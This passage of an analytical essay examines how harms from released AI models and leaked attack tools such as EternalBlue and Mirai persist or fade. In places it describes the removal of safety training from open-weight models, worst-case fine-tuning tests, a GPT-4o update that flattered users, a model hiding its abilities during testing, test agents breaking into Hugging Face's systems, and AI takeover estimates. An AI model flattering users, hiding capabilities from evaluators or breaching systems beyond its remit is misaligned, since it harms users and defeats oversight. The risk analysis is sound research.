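Later tests also found poor performance. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) used more than 500,000 images designed to mimic real conditions, and fewer than half of the detectors had an AUROC above 0.60. *Fit for Purpose?* used real political deepfakes, and no academic or government detector reached 0.75. Commercial tools were better at scoring fakes as more suspect than real items, but they often labeled fakes as real unless an expert had adjusted their thresholds. These tests used different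 data, so they don't show whether detectors improved or declined after 2024.

How much detection matters depends on the harm. A voice clone used to trick someone into sending money works only if the victim believes it, so a good detector could prevent the loss. A woman whose colleagues pass round a fake nude of her is humiliated even if they all know it is fake. Detection matters for child abuse images because investigators need to know which ones show a child who is in danger now. The Internet Watch Foundation writes that its experts can often recognise an AI image only because they know the victim and know the event never happened.

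### What new offences can reach

In February 2025 the British government announced a new offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a generator of child abuse images. When the foundation published its report in March 2026, the bill creating the offence was still in the House of Lords, and the foundation expected it to become law within weeks. The European Union was negotiating a similar ban, while the United States had no federal law specifically against such generators.

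The British offence appears to be aimed at tools made or adapted for abuse. A person with an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would probably not commit it, but a person who adapted that copy to produce abuse images would. The police could then charge someone for having the tool without first finding images made with it, which could help against offenders who delete their pictures but keep the software.

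A criminal law cannot recall files people already have, but it may still do a lot of good by reducing the number of new copies. Suppose that 100,000 people have an abusive adapter, that a tenth of them delete or lose it each year, and that 20,000 others download it at the end of each year. After five years, about 141,000 people have it. If a law stopped all new downloads at the start, about 59,000 would have it, or 58% fewer, and the number of holders would halve every six to seven years. These figures are invented, and a real law would not stop every download, but they show that the effect depends on both how quickly people lose or discard their copies and how many new ones they make.

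The law probably has the most influence over public websites, which have owners and addresses. Civitai's ban is some evidence of this, since the company gave regulation as its main reason. The law's influence is weakest over files that offenders exchange privately, especially across borders.

Other rules deal with the pictures rather than the tools. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Such measures can limit the damage whichever generator made the picture, and those that recognise pictures victims have already reported do not need updating for new generators. None of these measures helps a victim whose picture circulates only in a private group.

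The British government is also giving bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation the power to test AI models for their ability to produce abuse images. The foundation wants models tested before and after release. With an open-weight model, developers can keep a fault out of the copies only if testing finds it before release.

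## Open-weight language models after release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model that runs on the company's own computers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that people have since downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use these two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* to show what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights.

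The gpt-oss-120b weights will work as well in 2030 as they did in 2025, but it is harder to say whether the harm will last as long. Newer models have already overtaken the model, and nobody seems to have measured how much damage people do with old language models. The benefits and risks of open weights are both durable because no provider can take the model away.

### Thousands of modified models

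Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo any such safeguard with enough further training. Many people share the resulting models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of language models in cybercrime, counts 11,598 models without the usual safeguards among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. Users added 42 of them in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only about 17% of the 11,598.

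10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) lists 3,471 original modified models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged versions, compressed to run more easily on ordinary computers. The two studies used different search methods, so the difference between their totals does not show a trend. One account made 11% of the repackaged versions, and both the account and its models have since disappeared from Hugging Face. But other accounts and sites hold copies, so a model can remain available after any one page is removed.

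These counts measure how many such models are available, not how much harm they cause. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended such models. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud, and judged that the rest could have legitimate uses. The number of published projects doesn't measure how many crimes were committed, and competent criminals presumably keep their projects private.

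### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before it released gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Other developers had mostly tested how often their open-weight models refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to how a modified model will behave. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch.

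The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, using practice questions and a web browser, and the other in cybersecurity, using 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared both with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared the biology version with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models of the time.

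On OpenAI's four biology tests, the version of gpt-oss with extra biology training beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did without the extra training. Cybersecurity training made little difference, and the version that received it also scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed completely without hints.

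OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In the version of their paper published at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues write that the results led them to believe the release would add only limited harm.

The test was much more demanding than counting refusals, but it could overstate or understate the danger of gpt-oss. The researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But their training sets were small and their software tools basic, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio took part in some of the testing.

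The comparison describes the situation in August 2025 and can change as the other available models and tools change. If OpenAI withdrew o3, gpt-oss would offer something that o3 no longer did, while each better open-weight model reduces what gpt-oss adds. Much of the improvement in biology came from the web browser, which is a separate tool, so a better search tool built in 2027 could make the 2025 model more capable without any change to its weights.

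### Newer models and a shrinking advantage

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for general ability. The table gives the scores for gpt-oss-120b and some competing models.

| Model | Released | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | hosted | 147.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | open-weight | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | open-weight | 140.8 |
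| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open-weight | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open-weight | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | open-weight | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | hosted | 159.4 |

By April 2026, gpt-oss-120b was 11 points behind the best open-weight model in the table and 19 behind the best hosted one. A criminal who wanted the most capable free model had no reason to choose it, though it might still appeal to someone with less computing power. If general ability is a fair guide to dangerous ability, the marginal risk of this release had probably become very small within a year.

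The total risk from open-weight models may have grown over the same months. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.7 points more than Qwen3, Kimi K2.5 scored 1.7 more than DeepSeek-V3.2, and Kimi K2.6 scored 3.4 more than Kimi K2.5. Each score's uncertainty range is about ten points wide, so a developer could fairly have described each release as roughly level with existing models. Together, though, the gains total 5.8 points in nine months. Because small increases can build up, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

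People also stop using old models. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked the use of 62 language models in scientific papers up to 2025. Use of a typical model rises after its release, peaks and then falls. The paper defines a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stays above half of its peak. Models released a year later had lifespans about 23% shorter. At that rate, a model would last less than half as long as one released three years before it. Release year was a better predictor of lifespan than whether the weights were open.

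Some of this shortening may come from the method, because a recent model's lifespan could be measured only if its use had already peaked. But the result held when Trišović excluded the youngest models. A more serious problem is that criminals may not behave like scientists, who have good reasons to switch to the newest model. A fraudster whose old model writes convincing messages can keep using it for years.

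A developer can do a little to speed up a model's decline. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that a developer who discovers a danger should stop offering the download, which slows the model's spread, and release a safer replacement, which may make the old model obsolete sooner. The replacement would work best if it were also clearly more capable.

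### How far open models trail hosted ones

A provider can monitor a hosted model, ban users and add safeguards. Once an open-weight model matches it, people can use the same abilities without those controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes the lag before this happens as time for defenders to prepare. In its tests of hacking ability, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched hosted models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

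The newest estimate for hacking, from October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the institute's findings. It puts GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. The gap was about 7 months on a visual reasoning test in September, and it averaged 4 months on Epoch AI's general score between January and May.

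Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best models differ partly because they rely on different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the best American models, while the developer's results implied about 2 months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The longer estimates are probably more accurate, because developers can tune their models to public tests and the questions can end up in training data.

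The lag may also vary if progress comes in jumps. In April 2026, AISI tested two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and found some of the largest advances in hacking ability it had seen. AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar advances. In July, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3, whose developer was about to release its weights, was still significantly worse at hacking than the newest hosted models.

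Falling costs make open-weight models more useful to attackers and everyone else. In AISI's tests, one attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best hosted models from a year or less earlier. These figures compare different models, so they do not show how the cost of running a single released model changes over time, but that cost should also fall as computers get cheaper.

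### Whether society can adapt in time

A model's harm can fade even if the model stays the same, because its targets can change. Suppose criminals use an open-weight model to write messages that trick employees into revealing their passwords. If the employer starts to require a code from the employee's phone as well, a stolen password is no longer enough to log in. Bengio and colleagues list many similar measures, including offline backups against ransomware and checks by companies that make DNA to order, to avoid supplying dangerous sequences. Few of these measures depend on knowing which model an attacker used.

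Defensive measures cost money, and each organisation tends to spend too little on them because the benefits are spread across society. Bengio and colleagues also found little concrete evidence of how well most of these measures work against AI. Defence can also give attackers information. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

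Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's head, said a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, called this overstated and argued that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different targets. A large technology company may be able to adapt within a six-month lag, but the hospitals described earlier often lacked the staff to monitor their own prediction models.

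### A model that no company can withdraw

The control that let OpenAI undo its GPT-4o update also lets companies withdraw models that people depend on. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. Of these, 20,575 used a hosted model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those papers had used at least one version that its provider had since retired or announced it would retire. For 34.3%, the provider had already shut down at least one version. For 1,348 papers, every hosted model they had used from these companies was gone, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service.

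The real figures are probably higher, because only 14% of mentions of these models gave an exact version and many could not be matched to a date. The number of papers that relied on deprecated versions nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. Unlike the hospital models, which drift gradually, a hosted model may stay as accurate as ever until its provider turns it off, when its benefit to the user falls to zero.

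A researcher who has saved an open-weight model can rerun an old experiment years later. The science still isn't fully open, because developers often keep their training data secret. Other people can repeat the model's answers without being able to find out why it gives them. In Trišović's study, openness made little difference to how long scientists kept using a model. Most researchers move on to something newer whether or not the model is open.

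Open weights are also useful outside research. A clinic that drafts its notes with an open-weight model can keep its patients' records on its own computers, choose when to replace the model and test the new one first. A small company can adapt an open-weight model to a language that large developers neglect.

Bengio and colleagues argue that open weights are critical for people in poorer regions, who might otherwise miss out on AI. But Dong and colleagues found that countries where a larger share of research papers used open-weight models tended to be richer. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 20% to 33% more income per person. This is only a correlation, but it fits the fact that running a free model still requires expensive computers, while using a hosted one requires only an internet connection and a small payment.

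### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths and benefits

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to weigh harms of this kind against benefits in the essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. He estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-guarded hosted models had this ability.

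Most of the estimate comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. Covid-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks the releases would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would therefore take an increase of about 0.3 points, or some chance of a deadlier pandemic.

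Greenblatt still thinks the benefits probably outweigh this harm. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies study how to keep AI under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. The releases would have to reduce that toll by only one part in 16,000 to offset a year of 100,000 deaths. If the expected toll is a thousand times smaller, the releases would have to reduce it by one part in 16, which is much harder to believe.

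Greenblatt would not campaign for such releases because the deaths are more certain than the benefits. Greenblatt also advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against them. This view would change if models could speed up AI research by about half or copy themselves and survive without human help. The case for release would also weaken if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to hosted models.

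One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models and had mostly worked with much smaller ones, which would become dangerous later. If so, developers could preserve most of the research benefit by releasing only small models. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time. Another reader pointed out that terrorists already have many simpler ways to cause great damage and seldom use them. Greenblatt accepted that there are few potential attackers but thought even a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify such low probabilities.

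Other replies argued that the essay understated the danger. A country such as North Korea might be unable to build a leading model but able to retrain a released one. A pandemic might also impair society's judgement just when it had important decisions to make about AI. And if a model hid its abilities during testing, the developer might release something far more dangerous than it realised. One sceptic thought the warnings were self-interested, since the leading AI companies would gain if people feared open models.

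Greenblatt gives the deaths as a yearly rate, so the total depends on how long they continue. Greenblatt expects them to rise as knowledge of dangerous viruses spreads, and to stop only when biological defences are far better. The research benefit may not last as long. If safety researchers need a model close to the best available, its value to them could fall sharply within a year, while people who might misuse it need only a model capable enough to do harm.

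### Filtering the training data

A developer can do little to reduce the harm of an open-weight model after release, so it has more reason to act beforehand. One method is to remove documents about a dangerous subject from the training data. Ordinary safety training teaches a model not to reveal what it knows, while a filtered model never learned the material, so anyone who wants its help with that subject has to teach it first.

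In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered information related to biological threats out of language models' training data. The filtered models did worse on questions about that subject, and undoing the effect took up to 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). AISI, which took part in the research, says that filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining as defences added later, with no significant loss of other abilities. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, but Casper and colleagues point out that it also removed many harmless documents.

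The 2026 study extends the idea to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but no worse at predicting others. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because the most capable models are usually large.

The main evidence against filtering comes from gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biological material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two had similar general ability, and gpt-oss was no worse at biology than that ability would suggest. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the filtering had not produced "easy wins". But half of a large dataset may be enough to learn from, and the two models may have differed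 in other ways. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt partial filtering, but weaker evidence against thorough filtering.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, write that filtering seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. In cybersecurity, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, so a developer who removed it would make the model less useful for ordinary programming. A filtered model with a web browser might also be able to look up some of what it never learned.

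Greenblatt guesses that filtering or similar methods might cut the risk of bioterrorism from open-weight models to a half or a third. If so, the reduction would apply to every copy from the first day and require no upkeep. But it might not last, because the protection comes mainly from the cost of retraining. Leading models learn from trillions of tokens, so retraining on 305 million tokens would be a serious obstacle for most amateurs but a minor one for a well-funded group, and the cost will fall as computing gets cheaper. Only one person has to retrain the model, because that person can then share it with everyone else.

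## Leaked attack software and the patches that blunt it

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022 and the language model gpt-oss-120b from 2025, so nobody can know yet how much harm people will do with a released AI model in its tenth year. Leaked attack software has a longer record. The source code of Mirai, a program that takes over cameras and home routers, became public in 2016, and EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers, became public in 2017. Anyone could copy either one, and the copies don't degrade over time.

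EternalBlue depended on a single flaw in Windows and became less useful as people updated their computers. Mirai's users, by contrast, have kept adding new ways to break into devices, and criminals who built on its code launched record-breaking attacks in 2025.

### EternalBlue and the patch that came before it

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets outsiders do things they shouldn't. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is an update that fixes it. EternalBlue is an exploit for a vulnerability in the way Windows computers share files. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of a set of tools stolen from other hackers. SC Magazine describes those hackers as widely associated with the US National Security Agency.

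In May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and locked people's files for ransom. A similar attack, NotPetya, followed in June. The victims included many businesses and Britain's National Health Service. EternalBlue did not work on computers with the patch, which had been out for two months when WannaCry struck.

Attempts to use the exploit continued for years. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* reports that the company's security software detected WannaCry more often than all other ransomware combined in the first half of 2019. Rapid7 (2020), which runs decoy computers to attract attackers, recorded about 1.5 million EternalBlue connections to them from one cloud provider's servers. These figures count attempts rather than damage, since an infected computer keeps trying to infect others even if nearly all of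 them have the patch.

The number of unpatched computers is a better guide to the remaining danger. In *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, Kopriva (2022) used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 5,565 computers that still appeared vulnerable. Some were probably decoys, but Shodan can't detect computers inside a company's private network, where WannaCry could also spread.

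It is hard to say how fast the number fell. SecurityWeek quotes a 2018 estimate that 2.3 million devices exposed the old file-sharing system to the internet, but many of those may have had the patch, so comparing that figure with the 5,565 would greatly exaggerate the decline.

Some other famous vulnerabilities have lasted longer. Kopriva (2020), in *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear*, found 204,878 systems still open to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in encryption software, and 246,869 open to BlueKeep, a 2019 flaw in Windows. Neither flaw had led to an outbreak like WannaCry, so the systems' owners may have felt less pressure to patch them. If so, EternalBlue is less dangerous now partly because of the damage it caused in 2017.

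### Mirai and its descendants

The program Mirai broke into devices whose owners had never changed the factory password. The hijacked devices formed a botnet, a network of machines controlled by one operator. The operator could make them all send traffic to a website until it stopped responding, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked the program for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. In September, its operators took journalist Brian Krebs's website offline for nearly four days with 620 gigabits of traffic per second.

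Mirai's creators published the source code on 30 September. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 separate groups of control servers, though they could not prove that each had a different operator. Three weeks after the release, one of the newer botnets attacked Dyn, a company that helped web browsers find sites. By then the original botnet was no longer the largest, so catching its creators would probably have done little to stop the attacks.

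In late November, a new Mirai variant exploited a flaw in home routers, and the number of infected devices briefly reached 600,000. The number fell after Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers, and by the end of February 2017 only about 100,000 were infected. On Telefónica Colombia's network, infections fell by 98.5%, which suggests that the company intervened. Defenders could therefore reduce the harm from Mirai too, especially where one company controlled many devices.

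Each of these repairs closed only some of the ways in, and anyone with the source code could add others. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) reports that Mirai's share of malware samples targeting connected devices fell from about 49% in 2017 to 31% in 2018. The number of Mirai samples still rose, from roughly 17,000 to 25,000, because the total more than doubled.

Mirai's published attack code was still in use in August 2026, when security researchers described a new botnet called Evooo1Bot. Poireault (2026), in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*, reports that it turns hijacked devices into relays, which can hide where a criminal's traffic comes from. The botnet combines Mirai's code with exploits for ten known vulnerabilities, according to Fortinet's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026). The oldest of the ten was catalogued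 in 2007 and the newest in 2025, nine years after Mirai's release.

The attacks have also become much larger. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Aisuru, a botnet built on Mirai's code, produced a flood of 29.6 terabits per second in October 2025. The flood was about 48 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs's website, but it lasted only a few seconds and hit a server designed to measure such attacks. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* records an attack of 31.4 terabits per second.

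KrebsOnSecurity estimated that Aisuru had about 300,000 devices, roughly as many as Mirai had in September 2016. If that is right, most of the growth in attack size came from faster internet connections and more powerful devices. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from such attacks, put the number at 1 to 4 million, which would mean that some of the growth came from having more devices. Faster connections and more powerful devices made old code more destructive, whereas a hospital model gets worse as the world changes.

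Publishing Mirai's code did not cause all of this harm. Joven lists four similar programs whose code was already public by 2014, and criminals could have built on one of those instead. Mirai was better at finding vulnerable devices than Bashlite, the best known of the four, so publishing its code probably added substantial risk in 2016. Nobody can say how much of an attack in 2025 would have happened if the code had not been published.

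### Botnets after a police operation

Police can seize the servers that control a botnet, but the infected devices remain vulnerable. After US authorities shut down the Rapper Bot botnet in August 2025, rival operators took over its devices. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network security company Netscout, told KrebsOnSecurity that such devices generally get infected again within minutes, even after their owners clean them.

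In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru and three other botnets. The four had together infected more than 3 million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026). Cloudflare suggests the operation may explain why attacks above one terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third.

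The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Cloudflare's figures imply about 130 such attacks in the first quarter, so the number rose sixfold just after the operation and then fell. During the first half of the year, attackers had also shifted from botnet floods to reflection, in which they trick other people's servers into sending traffic to the victim. One common kind of reflection attack almost disappeared in the third quarter, which may account for some of the fall. Mirai was still active. In August alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it attributed to Mirai, about a fifth of everything it blocked at the network level that quarter.

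### How fast organisations install patches

If patches remove a fixed share of the remaining weaknesses each day, the danger from an exploit decays exponentially. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) assumes this in a mathematical model of cybersecurity. In the model, the share of systems patched after t days is 1 − e^(−t/144), so half are patched after 100 days.

Patching slows down over time. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) cites data from almost 300 companies, which took a median of 100 days to fix a vulnerability. With a constant half-life of 100 days, they would have fixed 93% after 392 days, but they had fixed only 75%. A half-life estimated from the first few months would therefore make the danger seem to disappear much sooner than it does.

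More recent data show the same pattern among vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists in a public catalogue. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analysed more than a billion repair records from customers of the security company Qualys. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the vulnerability, up from 27% the year before. If repairs had continued at that pace, less than 1% of cases would have been open after six months. Instead, about 9%, or 47 million, had no prospect of being fixed soon.

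Verizon, the American telecoms company, drew on these records for its yearly study of data breaches. The organisations it examined fully fixed only 26% of the listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38%, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days.

Organisations still fixed more cases than in any previous year in Abbasi's data, but the total number of cases rose by 78%. The median organisation had 16 listed vulnerabilities to fix, compared with 11 a year earlier. Abbasi, whose company sells security software and could benefit from the advice, recommends automating the work. The growing workload is a problem whether or not automation is the right solution.

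Some vulnerable systems disappear only when their owners replace them. *How quickly do we patch?* (Kopriva, 2025) examined 30 months of Shodan data and found that the number of exposed systems usually fell at a roughly steady rate before levelling off. The sharpest drops came from retired systems. For example, many vulnerable mail servers went offline in spring 2023, soon after Microsoft stopped supporting their version. These results are only a rough guide, because Shodan can detect only about a sixth of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue and sometimes incorrectly reports whether a system has a patch.

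Attackers exploit the systems that remain unpatched. Many of the vulnerabilities they targeted most in 2024 were more than five years old, according to Censys' *On the Internet, Everything Old is Exploitable Again*.

### How long secret exploits last

A software company can't patch a vulnerability it doesn't know about. Such a flaw is called a zero-day, and criminals or governments that find one may keep it secret for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's first private discovery and its public disclosure. A quarter went undisclosed for less than 1.5 years and another quarter for more than 9.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017).

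These figures are close to exponential decay. If every flaw had the same constant chance of disclosure and an average life of 6.9 years, a quarter would last less than 2.0 years and a quarter more than 9.6. The half-life would be about 4.8 years. A flaw that had stayed secret for five years would be almost as likely to last another five as a new flaw would be to last its first five.

However, all the flaws in the sample came from one anonymous group of researchers, some of whom had worked for governments, and other groups may look for different kinds. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the average depends partly on an estimate of how long they would stay secret. Federal Times (2017) gives the share still secret as 40%, while Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* says it was more than half. The average also measures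 secrecy rather than harm, because a secret exploit harms nobody until someone uses it, and a disclosed one still works on unpatched computers.

Even so, the half-life of a secret flaw, nearly five years, is far longer than the 100 days companies took to fix half of their known flaws. Much of that difference is due to the people who write and install patches.

The study also bears on whether governments should tell software companies about the flaws they find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains that a government has little reason to disclose a flaw that is likely to last for years and that others seldom discover. EternalBlue is a strong argument for disclosure, because an agency can lose an exploit to a thief even when it is right that nobody else will find the flaw.

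### What AI had changed by 2026

AI has made it faster to find vulnerabilities and turn them into exploits. In the RAND study, people took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw. By October 2026, as described earlier, an open-weight model could turn Firefox's published security fixes into attacks before users received the update.

Repairs have not kept up with reports of flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a backlog of these reports, many of them from AI, that has grown beyond what people can check. Some programmes that invited such reports have closed, including one run by the makers of curl, a common tool for transferring data. AI can also help write patches, but someone still has to test them and find a time to restart the affected machines.

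The effect on actual attacks was less clear. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, found that most attackers who used AI in the first half of 2026 were adding it to existing methods. Verizon (2026) found that exploited vulnerabilities had become the most common way into a victim's systems, accounting for 31% of breaches, up from 20%. However, Verizon notes that its data predate the latest models, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the rise to slow patching rather than AI.

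Faster attacks would do the most harm to organisations that are now fairly quick to patch. Suppose attackers take 22 days to build an exploit after a patch comes out, and AI cuts this to one day. A company that patches half of its remaining computers every 100 days would have 99% of them exposed rather than 86% when the attacks begin. A company that does so every 10 days would have 93% exposed rather than 22%. The faster company would lose most of its advantage, although it would still finish patching sooner.

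### Counting the defenders' work as a cost

When the harm from a released tool declines, it is often partly because other people paid to reduce it. Suppose a leaked exploit would cause $10 million of damage a year for five years if nobody responded, but companies spend $15 million on patching and limit the total damage to $10 million. The patching is worthwhile because it prevents $40 million of damage, but the leak still costs $25 million. Counting only the damage would miss more than half of that cost and might suggest that the harm faded on its own.

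Unlike hospitals, which pay for upkeep to preserve a model's benefit, defenders pay to reduce the harm from somebody else's software. Robert Coelho, who has spent years protecting game servers from DDoS attacks, told KrebsOnSecurity that a defender needs to spend at least $1 million a month on network capacity to withstand the largest ones. Defenders may have to keep paying even when there are no attacks, because the capacity has to be ready before one starts.

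It is hard to tell how much of this spending is due to one release. A single Windows update may fix dozens of flaws, and a company would install most updates even if EternalBlue had never leaked. Only the extra work, such as emergency patching in May 2017, is clearly due to the leak. Similarly, a network built to survive Mirai also protects against other botnets.

The people who could most easily prevent the harm may have little reason to do so. The owner of a hijacked camera may never notice, because the camera still works and the attack hits someone else. Deutsche Telekom could fix its customers' routers itself, but no one has the same control over millions of cheap cameras from many manufacturers.

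### Harms that no patch can fix

EternalBlue is a poor guide to the future of most harmful AI models because it needed one particular flaw, which Microsoft could remove from every computer that installed the update. An AI system that finds new flaws would be more like Mirai, because defenders would have to keep fixing different weaknesses while the tool stayed the same.

The comparison is weakest when the target is a person. Microsoft can send the same patch to millions of computers, but there is no similar way to teach millions of people to recognise a cloned voice. Training may help for a while, but people forget it, new employees need it too, and the fakes keep getting better. It is often easier to change the procedures people follow. For example, if a company requires a second employee to call back on a known number before any large transfer, a perfect imitation of the director's voice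 is not enough to get the money. Such procedures can't protect a teenager whose classmates are sharing a forged nude, because the image hurts them even if everyone knows it is fake.

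## Benefits that have lasted: protein structures and driverless cars

When the AI system AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape correctly, the prediction will still be correct in ten years, even if nobody maintains it. The shape depends on chemistry, which people can't change, whereas EternalBlue became less useful because people updated the computers it attacked.

Driverless cars work in a world that changes daily, yet those of the American company Waymo have kept a far better injury record than human drivers on city streets. Waymo puts great effort into achieving this, but its efforts have not been enough on freeways, where it had to stop its service twice in 2026. The hypothesis already allows for benefits that last because somebody maintains them, so only the protein structures are evidence against it.

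### Predictions about something that stays the same

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists want to know it when they study a disease or look for a drug. Finding the shape by experiment is slow. When Macinchem published *PDB reaches a quarter of a million structures*, the public archive of experimental results held 250,741 structures, including 20,000 from 2025.

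AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. It compares the amino acid chain with related chains from other species. Positions that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein.
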